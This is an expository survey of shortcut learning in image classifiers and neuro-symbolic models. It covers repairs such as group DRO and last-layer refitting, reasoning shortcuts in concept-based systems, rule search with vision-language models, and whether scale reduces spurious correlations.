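These results depend on having enough exceptions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the repairs under harsher conditions, training 18-layer ResNets from random weights on 800 pictures with only eight in each rare group. In their simplest task, the network had to tell whether a small square was dark or bright, and background brightness was the confounder. Worst-group accuracy was 1.8% before any repair, 4.8% after refitting the last layer, and 50.3% after group DRO.

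The refit's poor result doesn't show that the features lacked the square. The balanced set had just 32 pictures, all from the training set, so the network had already fitted them. Delzer and Bender acknowledge that this probably made the method less effective. With only two validation pictures per rare group, it was also hard to choose the best version of each network.

They also tried replacing human group labels with labels from an automatic method that sorts pictures by their heat maps. For four of the nine datasets, they couldn't get usable labels this way. On photographs of ovarian follicles, the refit raised the average accuracy over the four groups from 72.5% to 82.7% with true labels, but only to 76.1% with automatic ones.

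The most reliable repair in the comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't use group labels. A program alters each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher checks whether the correct class has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered picture goes into the training set with its original label. This raised worst-group accuracy on the squares to 88.3%. But the teacher in these experiments was another network trained on balanced pictures, so the information about what to ignore came from that network instead of group labels.

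### Cutting out the bird

Another solution is to remove the background before classifying the picture. Rubinstein and colleagues do this with a method called OCCAM, which requires no further training. One network divides the picture into objects. For each object, the program replaces everything else with grey, crops the picture around the object and passes the result to a CLIP network. The program then selects the cut-out that seems to show the main object and classifies it. For Waterbirds, CLIP compares the cut-out with the names of individual bird species, and the program sorts the best-matching species into "land" or "sea".

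The researchers compared two ways of finding the objects. FT-Dinosaur is a recent slot-based model that learns to separate objects without human-drawn outlines. HQES is a segmentation network trained to outline every object in a picture. With the 50-layer CLIP ResNet, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.9% for whole pictures, 83.3% with FT-Dinosaur's masks and 92.5% with HQES's masks. The HQES result is about the same as that of a ResNet with a refitted last layer.

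However, these scores depend on knowing the true class label, which a real application wouldn't have. The program selected the cut-out for which CLIP gave the correct class the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues state that they did this to measure the quality of the cut-outs, not to propose a usable method. For a larger CLIP vision transformer, they also report scores with a selection rule that doesn't use the label, but relies on how uncertain the predictions of five CLIP networks are for each cut-out.

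| Masks for the CLIP transformer | Worst group, selected without the label | Worst group, selected with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Slot model (FT-Dinosaur) | 83.8 | 92.1 |
| Segmentation network (HQES) | 86.8 | 96.0 |

When masks were selected without the label, the slot masks added almost nothing to the transformer's 83.6% accuracy on whole pictures, and the HQES masks added about three points. With the true outlines of the birds, the transformer scored 96.7%. Removing the background therefore works very well once the right object has been identified, and identifying it is now the harder part. On another test, in which objects appear on backgrounds from unrelated classes, HQES masks selected without the label lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%.

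The main attraction of slot-based models is that they separate objects, but HQES does this better. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, its masks overlapped the true objects by 63.8% on average, compared with 29.9% for FT-Dinosaur. HQES had the advantage of training on about 150,000 pictures with outlined objects. Rubinstein and colleagues see no good reason to forgo such supervision when it is available, and they suggest that researchers judge slot models by what they contribute to later tasks.

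Object slots can still help decide which pictures need more weight during training. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduce CoBalT, which uses slots to discover recurring concepts in the training pictures and then balances these concepts while training an ordinary ResNet classifier. CoBalT reaches 90.6% on Waterbirds in the list by Rubinstein and colleagues, without human labels for the groups.

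### From forests to grey cubes

Cutting out objects wouldn't remove the main shortcut in CLEVR-Hans, because a perfect cut-out of a grey cube is still grey. OCCAM also classifies a single object, while each CLEVR-Hans3 rule requires two.

Group DRO can't help here because the rare groups are empty. If we group the class 1 pictures by the colour of the large cube, all the training pictures are in the grey group and the other seven groups have none. The worst-group objective can't include an empty group, so it does no more than ordinary training to stop the network from relying on grey. The usual CLEVR-Hans validation set has the same gap, so it can't provide balanced data for refitting the last layer. Either method would need new scenes with cubes of other colours, like the unconfounded pictures that Turan and colleagues added for their concept-based classifiers.

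More confounders make the problem worse. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that each additional confounder divides the data into smaller groups, and that a few pictures can't represent the variety within a group. Counterfactual knowledge distillation can create pictures for an empty group, but it takes a lot of computation when there are more than two classes.

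Even if the extra scenes were available, refitting the last layer would help only if the frozen features represented shape and colour separately. The new layer can reduce the weight on grey if one feature responds to cubes and another to grey, but if a single feature responds only to grey cubes, no choice of weights will make it respond to a red cube. Results on Waterbirds are little help in predicting this, because the bird and the forest occupy different pixels and ImageNet training provides features for both.

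Evidence from confounders that belong to the object itself is mixed. On CelebA, where hair colour and gender are attributes of the same person, the refit raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%. Kirichenko and colleagues also recovered the digits in ColorMNIST from networks that had relied entirely on colour. In the follicle photographs, the confounder is the size of the follicle, and Delzer and Bender raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8% with the refit and to 66.7% with group DRO. (The test set had only about 150 pictures, so these figures are rough.)

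The preference for texture was harder to correct. When shape and texture indicate different classes, an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet chooses the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on stylised pictures, in which texture no longer indicates the class, and the share rose to 34.0%. A ResNet trained entirely on such pictures reached 81.4%. Refitting the last layer therefore corrected only part of the preference, and the rest apparently lay in the features.

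No published experiment seems to have tried group DRO or a last-layer refit on CLEVR-Hans. Testing the refit would take little compute. An experimenter could freeze the ResNet that got 12% of class 1 right, fit a new last layer to a few hundred scenes with cubes in every colour, and measure accuracy on class 1 again. A large improvement would mean that the network had encoded cubes of all colours and had only given grey too much weight. If accuracy stayed low despite a good-sized balanced set, the shortcut would probably be in the features, and the repair would have to change the earlier layers too.

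## When neuro-symbolic models take shortcuts themselves

The rule learners that did best on CLEVR-Hans got their facts from perception modules trained on property labels. Without those labels, a system given the correct rule for class 1, "a large cube and a large cylinder", must learn what a large cube looks like from the class labels alone. A perception network that detected large cubes only when they were grey would fit every training picture. The large cube in class 1 is always grey, and missing a red one in another class doesn't change the classification, because those pictures never contain both a large cube and a large cylinder. The system would therefore fail on red cubes even though its written rule was correct.

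This is a reasoning shortcut, a correct answer that a neuro-symbolic model reaches through concepts that don't mean what they should. Popper had the opposite problem on the trains, where it was given perfect symbols. CLEVR-Hans is poorly suited to finding reasoning shortcuts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) points out that the dataset usually comes with exhaustive concept labels, which hide what a model would do without them.

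### Two bits and their XOR

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to reasoning shortcuts, works through the smallest example. The input is two pictures, each showing a handwritten 0 or 1. The same network reads each picture separately, and a fixed rule then computes the XOR of the two readings, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The training labels give only the XOR.

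A network that reads one bit at a time can map true bits to predicted bits in four ways. It can read them correctly (the identity), swap 0 and 1, always answer 0, or always answer 1. The table shows the XOR that each mapping produces.

| True bits | Correct label | Identity | Swap | Always 0 | Always 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
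| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two constant mappings get half the labels wrong, so training can eliminate them. The swap gets every label right even though it misidentifies every digit. More data can't eliminate it, because the table already contains all possible pairs.

The tie is exact even when the network is unsure. DeepProbLog, a well-known neuro-symbolic system, computes the probability of a label $y$ for an input $x$ by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations $c$ that lead to it:

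$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c\,:\,\beta(c) = y} p(c \mid x),$$

where $\beta$ is the fixed rule. Say the network gives the first digit a 90% chance of being 1 and the second an 80% chance of being 0. The probability that they differ is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$. A network with all its readings swapped gets $0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8$, which is the same number. The training error is therefore the same too, and nothing in the labels pushes the network towards the correct reading.

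Changing the rule can prevent this shortcut. If the labels gave the sum of the bits instead of the XOR, a model that swapped 0 and 1 would predict 2 for two zeros instead of 0, and training would penalize the error.

### Counting the mappings that fit

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, turned this into a general count. Let $g$ be a combination of true concepts, such as (0, 1), and let $S$ be the set of combinations that occur in the training data. Let $\alpha$ be a mapping from true concepts to predicted ones, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of all such mappings that the network could learn. The rule $\beta$ again turns concepts into a label. The number of reasoning shortcuts is then

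$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \in S\} \; - \; 1.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a mapping that gives the right label on every training combination and 0 for any other. The final subtraction removes the identity, which always fits. For the two bits, $\mathcal{A}$ has four members, two of which fit, so one shortcut remains. The formula assumes that each picture determines its true concepts and that each combination of concepts determines one label. It counts only deterministic mappings, but in systems like DeepProbLog, any weighted mixture of two mappings that fit also fits.

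The number of shortcuts depends heavily on what the network can learn. If the network processes both bits together, it can map each of the four pairs to any of the four, which gives $4^4 = 256$ mappings. Sixteen of them preserve the XOR, so there are 15 shortcuts instead of one. With three bits processed together, four combinations produce each label, so $4^4 \times 4^4 = 65{,}536$ mappings fit the labels.

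rsbench, a benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, includes a program that does this count before any training. It assumes that each predicted concept depends on a single true one. For the AND of three bits, the program finds six mappings that fit a complete training set, which are the six possible orders of the bits, including the correct one. For the XOR of three bits, it finds 24, because flipping any two bits leaves the XOR unchanged. With only one training example, the XOR count rises to 192.

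*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the same question as a constraint satisfaction problem and traces the shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In its example with four digits, a network can swap 1 and 2 and still satisfy every addition in the task.

For DeepProbLog and similar systems, a count of zero means that, given enough data, any network that fits the labels perfectly has also learned the right concepts.

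### A pedestrian that counts as a red light

A reasoning shortcut does no damage as long as the task stays the same, because the labels are right and obey the rule. It causes problems when someone reuses the concepts for a different task. Marconato and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car with the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop". During training, its network learns to report a red light whenever either is present, so the car stops every time it should.

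An engineer then installs the same network in an ambulance and adds an exception that lets the vehicle cross a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians in the road. When a person steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian". Applying the rule correctly to these outputs allows the ambulance to go.

### Right labels, wrong concepts

These shortcuts turn up in practice, and often. Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic model on the XOR of three bits and on the sum of two handwritten digits, with every combination in the training set. Besides DeepProbLog, they used Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth, and the Semantic Loss, which uses the rule only as a penalty during training. They kept 30 models of each kind that fitted the labels well. On XOR, all of them had learned a shortcut. On the sums,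 between 83% and 100% had. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero in every case. (A single network that swaps 0 and 1 can't cheat on three bits, because flipping all three changes the XOR.)

Separate processing stops helping when the training set leaves out combinations. Suppose it contains only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could classify the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and both sums would still be correct. A standard test called MNIST-EvenOdd applies this principle by training on 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones.

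In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues ran five models on this test and on computer-drawn traffic scenes, where a model must predict whether a car may go forward, stop or turn. They also tested the driving models under the ambulance rule. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Digit sums: labels | Digit sums: concepts | Driving: labels | Driving: concepts | Driving with the new rule: labels |
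|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (neuro-symbolic) | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Network (neuro-symbolic) | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept-bottleneck model | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain neural network | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP features with a neural classifier | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog got nearly all the sums right while misidentifying nearly all the digits. Its digit accuracy was 0.06, below the roughly 0.10 expected from random guessing, which suggests that it misread digits systematically rather than at random. It used only about half of the ten digits to produce its answers.

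The concept-bottleneck model predicts named concepts and then applies a learned linear layer instead of logic. It predicted the concepts best on both tasks, but it was the only model given concept labels: 100 labelled examples covering the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9, and about 700 driving examples. It predicted the driving labels poorly, probably because the linear layer is too simple to represent the traffic rules.

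The plain network and CLIP don't output concepts. The researchers extracted them afterwards with a probing method called TCAV, which can add noise, so the low concept scores in the last two rows are weaker evidence than DeepProbLog's. Even with the correct traffic rules, the two neuro-symbolic models scored only slightly higher on driving concepts (0.49 and 0.46) than the plain network did when probed (0.44). The plain network also predicted the original actions better on average, although its runs varied a lot.

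When the rule changed, DeepProbLog lost 18 points, the plain network lost 46 and CLIP lost only 9. DeepProbLog's advantage over the plain network is weak evidence for symbolic reasoning, because the plain network has no written rule to replace and CLIP lost even less than DeepProbLog.

Marconato and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 on real dashcam pictures described by 21 yes-or-no concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4% on the actions and 39.4% on the concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%.

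### What each remedy can guarantee

According to the counting formula, a remedy can change the rule, add training combinations, change what counts as a good fit, or restrict the mappings the network can learn.

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. In the XOR example, labelling one picture as a 0 rules out the swap, provided that the network treats other zeros the same way. Guaranteeing that a network learns the intended concepts can take many more labels in general. According to the introduction by Marconato and colleagues, a network that reads the whole scene at once may fit the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the others wrong, so in the worst case people would have to label every possible combination. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are over two million combinations, while the dashcam set has about 16,000 training pictures.

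The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) needs far fewer labels. It averages the network's internal representations of a handful of labelled examples of each concept to get a prototype, then classifies new inputs by their distance from the prototypes. If the concepts form clearly separate clusters, this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full concept labels would. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues for using a single labelled image per digit. With labels only for sums, a network could interpret every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2 without learning to read digits, and one labelled image of each digit is enough to show that this is wrong. The clustering condition matters, though. In the introduction's overview, concept labels and prototypes each prevented all shortcuts on digit sums and simple shapes, but neither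 prevented all of them on the dashcam pictures.

Well-chosen training examples can also prevent shortcuts without concept labels. For the two sums above, adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 is enough. The first forces the network to read the 5 correctly, which determines the 4, and the second determines the 3 and then the 2. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) builds a series of test tasks this way, adding sums such as 0 + 2 = 2 one at a time.

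When a model trains on several tasks at once, a mapping has to fit all of their rules. Marconato and colleagues tried this with three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0% when it learned only the sums, 38% when it learned only the products, and 99.8% when it learned both. The choice of tasks and examples still matters, because a sum and a product determine two numbers but not their order. In their introduction, Marconato and colleagues give the example of 4 and 5 (sum 9, product 20) and 3 and 2 (sum 5, product 6), and their claim that only the correct reading fits isn't quite right. A network that read every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 would also fit. Adding a pair such as 4 and 2 would rule this out.

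Reconstruction requires the network to rebuild the picture from its concepts. This prevents it from giving two different concepts the same symbol, because it couldn't rebuild two different digits from one symbol. It doesn't rule out a swap, since a network that labels every 0 as 1 can learn to draw a 0 from the symbol 1. When a network reads two bits together, 16 mappings fit the labels, and reconstruction would cut these to four. On MNIST-EvenOdd, reconstruction alone left the concept scores of all three neuro-symbolic models at about zero.

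The remedies worked better in combination, though not predictably. For DeepProbLog on MNIST-EvenOdd, concept labels alone left the concept score at 0.1%. The score rose to 88% with an added term that encourages the network to use all the digits about equally often, and to 96% when reconstruction was added as well. The equal-use term comes with no guarantee, and by itself it had not improved DeepProbLog's concepts. With all three remedies, the Semantic Loss model's concept score reached only 47%.

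Another approach tries to make the model's confidence reflect the shortcuts that remain. In the XOR example, a model that took both surviving mappings into account would be certain of the label and give each digit a 50% chance of being a 1. But if the model treats the two digits as independent, 50% for each gives all four pairs a probability of 25%, and half of those pairs lead to the wrong label. To be certain of the label, the model has to represent "either 1 and 0, or 0 and 1", which many neuro-symbolic systems can't do because they assume independence to save computation.

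One method, called bears, addresses this by training five to ten perception networks to find different mappings that fit. Where the networks disagree about a concept, the labels probably don't determine its meaning. Another method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step. Neither method removes shortcuts, but people can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label first. Marconato and colleagues report that choosing labels this way works better than using the confidence of an ordinary neuro-symbolic model, which tends to be high even for wrong concepts.

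### The case for named concepts

In fairness to symbolic methods, these checks and repairs are possible only because the concepts have names. If a car stops for a pedestrian but the model's explanation is "red light", a person looking at the picture can see the mistake. With a small set of labelled pictures, an engineer can tabulate which true concepts the model confuses, then add a label or a rule where it is needed. The engineer can also use the shortcut count to spot possible trouble before training. A ResNet that relies on grey cubes is harder to inspect and correct, as the feedback experiments on CLEVR-Hans3 showed.

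This is a good argument for building systems with named concepts, particularly if people will reuse the concepts or have to check the decisions. It doesn't bear on the 2025 claim, which was about accuracy. It also depends on someone checking, since the accuracy of the labels doesn't reveal the problem and the standard measures of concept quality all need concept labels. The names can also make the problem worse, because people who read "pedestrian" in a logical rule tend to assume the network's "pedestrian" means the same thing.

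### When the model learns the rule as well

The models so far either were given a fixed, correct rule or, like αILP and the other rule learners, learned one using labelled concepts. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied models that learn the concepts and the rule together, without concept labels. They call a wrong solution that fits all the labels a joint reasoning shortcut.

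Learning the rule makes things easier in one respect, because learned concepts have no names until a person assigns them. Swapping 0 and 1 is therefore not in itself an error. Bortolotti and colleagues count a solution as correct if its concepts match the true ones after reordering and renaming, and if its rule accounts for the renaming. When the network reads two bits separately and the training set contains all four pairs, both solutions that fit the data are correct by this definition.

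If we remove the pair (0, 1) from the training set but keep XOR as the fixed rule, the identity and the swap both still label that pair correctly. If the model has to learn the rule, however, it can give the pair either label. Four combinations of mapping and rule then fit the training data, and two of them mislabel the missing pair. Concept labels would exclude the swap but leave both versions of the rule, so the model could read every digit correctly and still learn the wrong rule.

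Bortolotti and colleagues give a similar example in which the model must classify the sum of two digits from 0 to 9 as odd or even. The training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even, but never an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can reduce each digit to 0 for even or 1 for odd and subtract the second from the first, which gives the right answer on all the training pairs but −1 on the missing kind. In their experiments, the learned rules were often much simpler than the true ones. A preference for short rules helped αILP avoid the grey cube, but here simplicity favoured the wrong solution.

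The usual remedies are also less effective in this setting. Concept labels and additional tasks help somewhat, but a model trained with concept labels can learn accurate concepts without learning the correct rule, as in the example with the missing pair. One theoretical guarantee still holds under similar assumptions. If no all-or-nothing joint shortcut exists, a model that fits the labels perfectly must have learned both the concepts and the rule correctly. According to Marconato and colleagues, nobody knew as of August 2026 whether stronger remedies exist.

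*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (Gao, Soldà and colleagues, 2026) presents γILP, a neuro-symbolic system that learns rules from images without labels for what the images show and invents its own predicates. It performs well on Kandinsky patterns, the drawings of coloured shapes that the Darmstadt group used. But it could reach high accuracy on those drawings through a joint shortcut, because an invented predicate can fit every label and still mean something other than what a person would read into it.

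## Large pretrained models: whether scale removes the shortcut

A system that has to learn its concepts and its rule from the same class labels can get both wrong. A large pretrained model has already learned what cubes, colours and metal look like from other pictures, so in principle it only has to find the rule. Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, tested how well vision-language models do this, partly on scenes from CLEVR-Hans3. These networks are trained on large collections of images and text, take pictures and questions as input, and answer in words.

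### Twenty pictures per rule

The researchers turned each of the three CLEVR-Hans3 classes into a separate yes-or-no task. The model received ten pictures from the class and ten that weren't, then classified twenty new pictures, half of them from the class, so guessing would score 50%.

In the direct version, the model looked at all twenty examples together and stated a rule in words. It then judged whether each new picture followed that rule. The other version, called Vision-Language Programs (VLP), used the same model only to describe pictures:

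1. The model named ten kinds of object and ten properties that seemed important in the examples.
2. Using only those words, it listed the objects in each picture with their properties, such as "cube, small, metal".
3. A conventional search program spent up to ten seconds combining the words into candidate rules, with operators such as "and", "or" and "not".
4. The program kept the rule that labelled the most examples correctly. If several rules tied, it chose the one with the highest prior probability, which is the product of the probabilities of the rule's parts. Longer rules therefore tend to lose ties.

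The table shows percentage accuracy on the new pictures, averaged over three runs. For the middle column, the model had to state a rule from the written object lists instead of the pictures.

| Model | Rule stated from pictures | Rule stated from object lists | Program search on object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 48.3 | 46.1 | 74.4 |
| InternVL3, 14 billion | 48.3 | 50.0 | 73.3 |
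| Kimi-VL | 50.0 | 52.2 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 46.1 | 56.1 | 86.1 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.1 |

(The middle figure for Qwen3-VL comes from a single run, in which the model failed to finish most of its answers.)

All five models did no better than guessing when they stated the rule from the pictures. The search program scored 16 to 40 points higher using the models' own descriptions, while the models gained little or nothing from them, so poor perception can't be the main reason they failed. This is good evidence that a symbolic search can find rules that a modest vision-language model misses, but it doesn't show that the search has to be symbolic, because the experiment didn't include a neural classifier trained on the same descriptions.

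The number of parameters made no clear difference. InternVL3 did about equally well at both sizes, and Qwen3-VL gained the least from the search. The best model was Qwen2.5-VL, but its size is uncertain because the results tables list 7 billion parameters and the setup description lists 72 billion.

Without program search, OpenAI's GPT-5 did much better, scoring 65.0% when it reasoned at length before answering. With program search, it scored 68.3% without reasoning and 70.0% with a little reasoning. Each score comes from one run on 60 pictures, so these are 39, 41 and 42 correct answers. The search cut the text GPT-5 processed to about a twelfth, but there is little sign that it improved accuracy.

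Program search was also less useful on photographs. On COCOLogic, whose rules concern everyday objects such as dogs and cars, it changed accuracy by between −7.8 and +9.5 points, depending on the model. On Bongard-OpenWorld, another set of photographs, both Qwen models did better without it. Wüst and colleagues found many wrong labels in that set. A search that tries to fit every example will fit the wrong labels too, while a loosely worded rule doesn't have to match every label.

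### Red objects and gold cylinders

In one of the CLEVR-Hans3 tasks, the search based on Qwen3-VL's descriptions found the rule "red object XOR not gold metallic cylinder". The rule accepts pictures that contain both a red object and a gold metal cylinder, or neither. It fitted 19 of the 20 examples, although the class has nothing to do with red objects or gold cylinders.

Nobody planted this shortcut. It is a coincidence of the kind that becomes likely when a program tries many rules on few pictures. A worthless rule that accepts half of all pictures at random has a chance of

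$$\frac{20 + 1}{2^{20}} \approx \frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

of fitting at least 19 out of 20 labels. Ten objects and ten properties give several hundred simple conditions, and joining these in pairs gives over a million rules. By this rough count, about twenty worthless rules per million would fit as well as the one about red objects did.

The program ranks rules by accuracy first, so it would have chosen a rule that fitted all twenty examples if the search had reached one. The intended rule probably didn't fit them all, because the models' descriptions contained mistakes. For instance, the descriptions often left out an object's size, even when "small" and "large" were on the list of properties.

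People could fix both problems once they had read the rules. Removing "red" and "gold" from the vocabulary raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy by 13.3 points. For InternVL3, the researchers added a function that compares an object's size with that of the others, and the 14-billion-parameter version then reached 96%. As with the feedback on properties in 2021, these gains relied on a person knowing which properties mattered.

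A ResNet trained on 9,000 pictures has almost the opposite difficulties. It starts without words for colours and shapes, and people can't read its rule. But a coincidence like the one with the gold cylinders would not hold across thousands of labelled pictures. The grey cube's link to the class does hold, and the cube would appear in all ten positive examples for a vision-language model too.

Wüst and colleagues did not test what happens then, because their new pictures came from the confounded validation set, where a rule that required a grey cube would have got a perfect score. They also give the correct rule for class 2 as "small metal cube and small metal sphere", which includes the confounder. That is a sensible reading of the confounded pictures, but it shows that prior knowledge of what "metal" means is not enough to tell whether the sphere has to be metal.

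The search might well have chosen the grey cube. The rule "a grey cube and a large cylinder" is no longer than the intended one, and ten negative examples will often include none of the rare pictures that count against it. The two rules will then tie, and the choice depends on how VLP weights each word $e$:

$$P(e) \propto \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{N_{\text{pos}}} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{pos}}}{n_{\text{pos}} + n_{\text{neg}}}.$$

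Here $n_{\text{pos}}$ and $n_{\text{neg}}$ count the positive and negative examples in which the word occurs, and $N_{\text{pos}}$ is the number of positive examples. "Grey" would occur in all ten positive pictures and perhaps five negative ones, so its weight would be $10/15 \approx 0.67$. "Large" would occur in nearly all twenty, so its weight would be about 0.5. The program would therefore choose "grey" over "large", and its rule would fail on most class 1 pictures with cubes of other colours.

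### More parameters or more pretraining data

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, provide the most direct evidence on which kind of scale helps. They tested 194 public CLIP-type models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, pretrained on 13 million to 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. The models were not trained on the test tasks. Each one classified a picture by matching it to the closest of several short descriptions, such as "a photo of a sedan car".

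The researchers measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on two datasets with confounders, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, gender correlates with hair colour. UrbanCars requires the model to tell city cars from country cars, such as pickups, and its confounders are the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The table shows rank correlations between model size and accuracy, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

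| Kind of scale | ImageNet, overall | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of pretraining data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger version had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average, but size had no dependable effect on worst-group accuracy. On average, worst-group accuracy fell by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 points on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars average is not very informative, because accuracy rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, sometimes by a lot. Three sizes of one model, SigLIP2, scored 82.4%, 34.4% and 50.4%, from smallest to largest. Four sizes of a CLIP model trained on two billion pairs scored 72.8%, 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4%.

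Some results favor large models. The correlation between parameter count and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19 when the researchers used more varied wordings for the descriptions. Larger models still did slightly better on pictures where both confounders pointed to the wrong answer (a correlation of 0.16), though the correlation was much stronger when both pointed to the right one (0.52). On Waterbirds, the CLIP transformer that Rubinstein and colleagues tested beat the smaller CLIP ResNet by about 11 points on whole pictures, but the two also differ in architecture. The UrbanCars study can't rule out an effect at larger sizes, because its largest model has 3.6 billion parameters, which is small for a vision-language model in 2026.

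The evidence that more pretraining data helps is stronger, up to a point. Models trained on unfiltered web collections of 13 million, 128 million, 1 billion and 12.8 billion image-text pairs averaged 21%, 41%, 62% and 61% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars. The gains there stopped at 1 billion pairs, but on CelebA models trained on the largest collection still did far better than those trained on the next largest (82% against 53%). The models weren't matched for size.

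Sarridis and colleagues also emphasise data quality. Models trained on a curated set called DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered set of similar size, and they attribute the 25-point gap to "curation alone". Their own figures make this doubtful. DFNDR-2B adds a step called dataset reinforcement to the filtering method behind an earlier set, DFN-2B, and models trained on DFN-2B averaged only 62.8%. In another comparison, between a filtered and an unfiltered set of a billion pairs each, models trained on either set scored 62.0% on UrbanCars, but those trained on the filtered set were 28 points ahead on CelebA. Curation seems to help against some confounders and not others.

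It makes sense that varied data would help more than extra parameters. A web collection contains pickups in cities and sports cars in the countryside, so the type of car doesn't always match the background. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which presents a test for large vision-language models, makes the related point that these models learn from diverse data and not for one particular label, so their shortcuts are mostly common associations that don't always hold. Pretraining can weaken such associations, and it can supply better features, as DINO did for D-OCB. But neither effect gives a model information about which rule is intended in CLEVR-Hans.

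### Rule finding in late 2026

The newest models have nearly solved the best-known tests of rule finding. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a model sees a few small coloured grids before and after a change and has to work out the change. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder set, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%, according to the *Results* page of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, as of November 20, 2026. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games with no instructions. The three models scored 100%, 99.1% and 97.7% on it, up from 7.8% for OpenAI's best model in July.

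These puzzles demand little perception, because a grid of coloured squares is already close to a table of symbols. Large pretrained models look less capable in tests with drawn scenes. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) used about 23,000 test problems, each with six pictures that follow a rule and six that don't. The rules concern properties such as counting, symmetry and containment. The program that drew the problems blocked easy shortcuts by rejecting any problem in which a simple irrelevant statistic, such as the number of objects, separated the two groups.

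GPT-6-Sol, one of OpenAI's models from September 2026, picked the right rule from a list of options in 68.8% of the ordinary problems and 84.1% of the problems that combined two rules. It did far worse when it had to state the rule itself, succeeding in 21.3% of the ordinary problems and 5.3% of the combined ones. A small language model graded these statements and disagreed with human graders about 6% of the time, so the 5.3% is very approximate, but a grading error of that size can't explain the gap of almost 80 points on the combined problems. The study predates GPT-6.2, which may do better.

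Xu and colleagues also trained four small models on 86,000 problems of the same kind. On new pictures of familiar rules, training raised the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL's score from 42.3% to 87.3%, well above that of the much larger GPT-6-Sol, which had no such training. On combinations missing from the training set, Qwen3-VL's score fell from 62.5% to 58.7%. Another model, UniLIP, improved on those combinations from 37.6% to 66.0%, but GPT-6-Sol still scored far higher than either model.

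In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), the player sees one scene that follows a hidden rule and one that doesn't, and can then build new scenes to find out whether they follow it. None of the CLEVR-Hans experiments allowed this. A player who suspected that only the size of a cube mattered could build the same scene with a red cube. This is the most direct way to separate a confounder from the rule, because the player can build the example that the original scenes lack.

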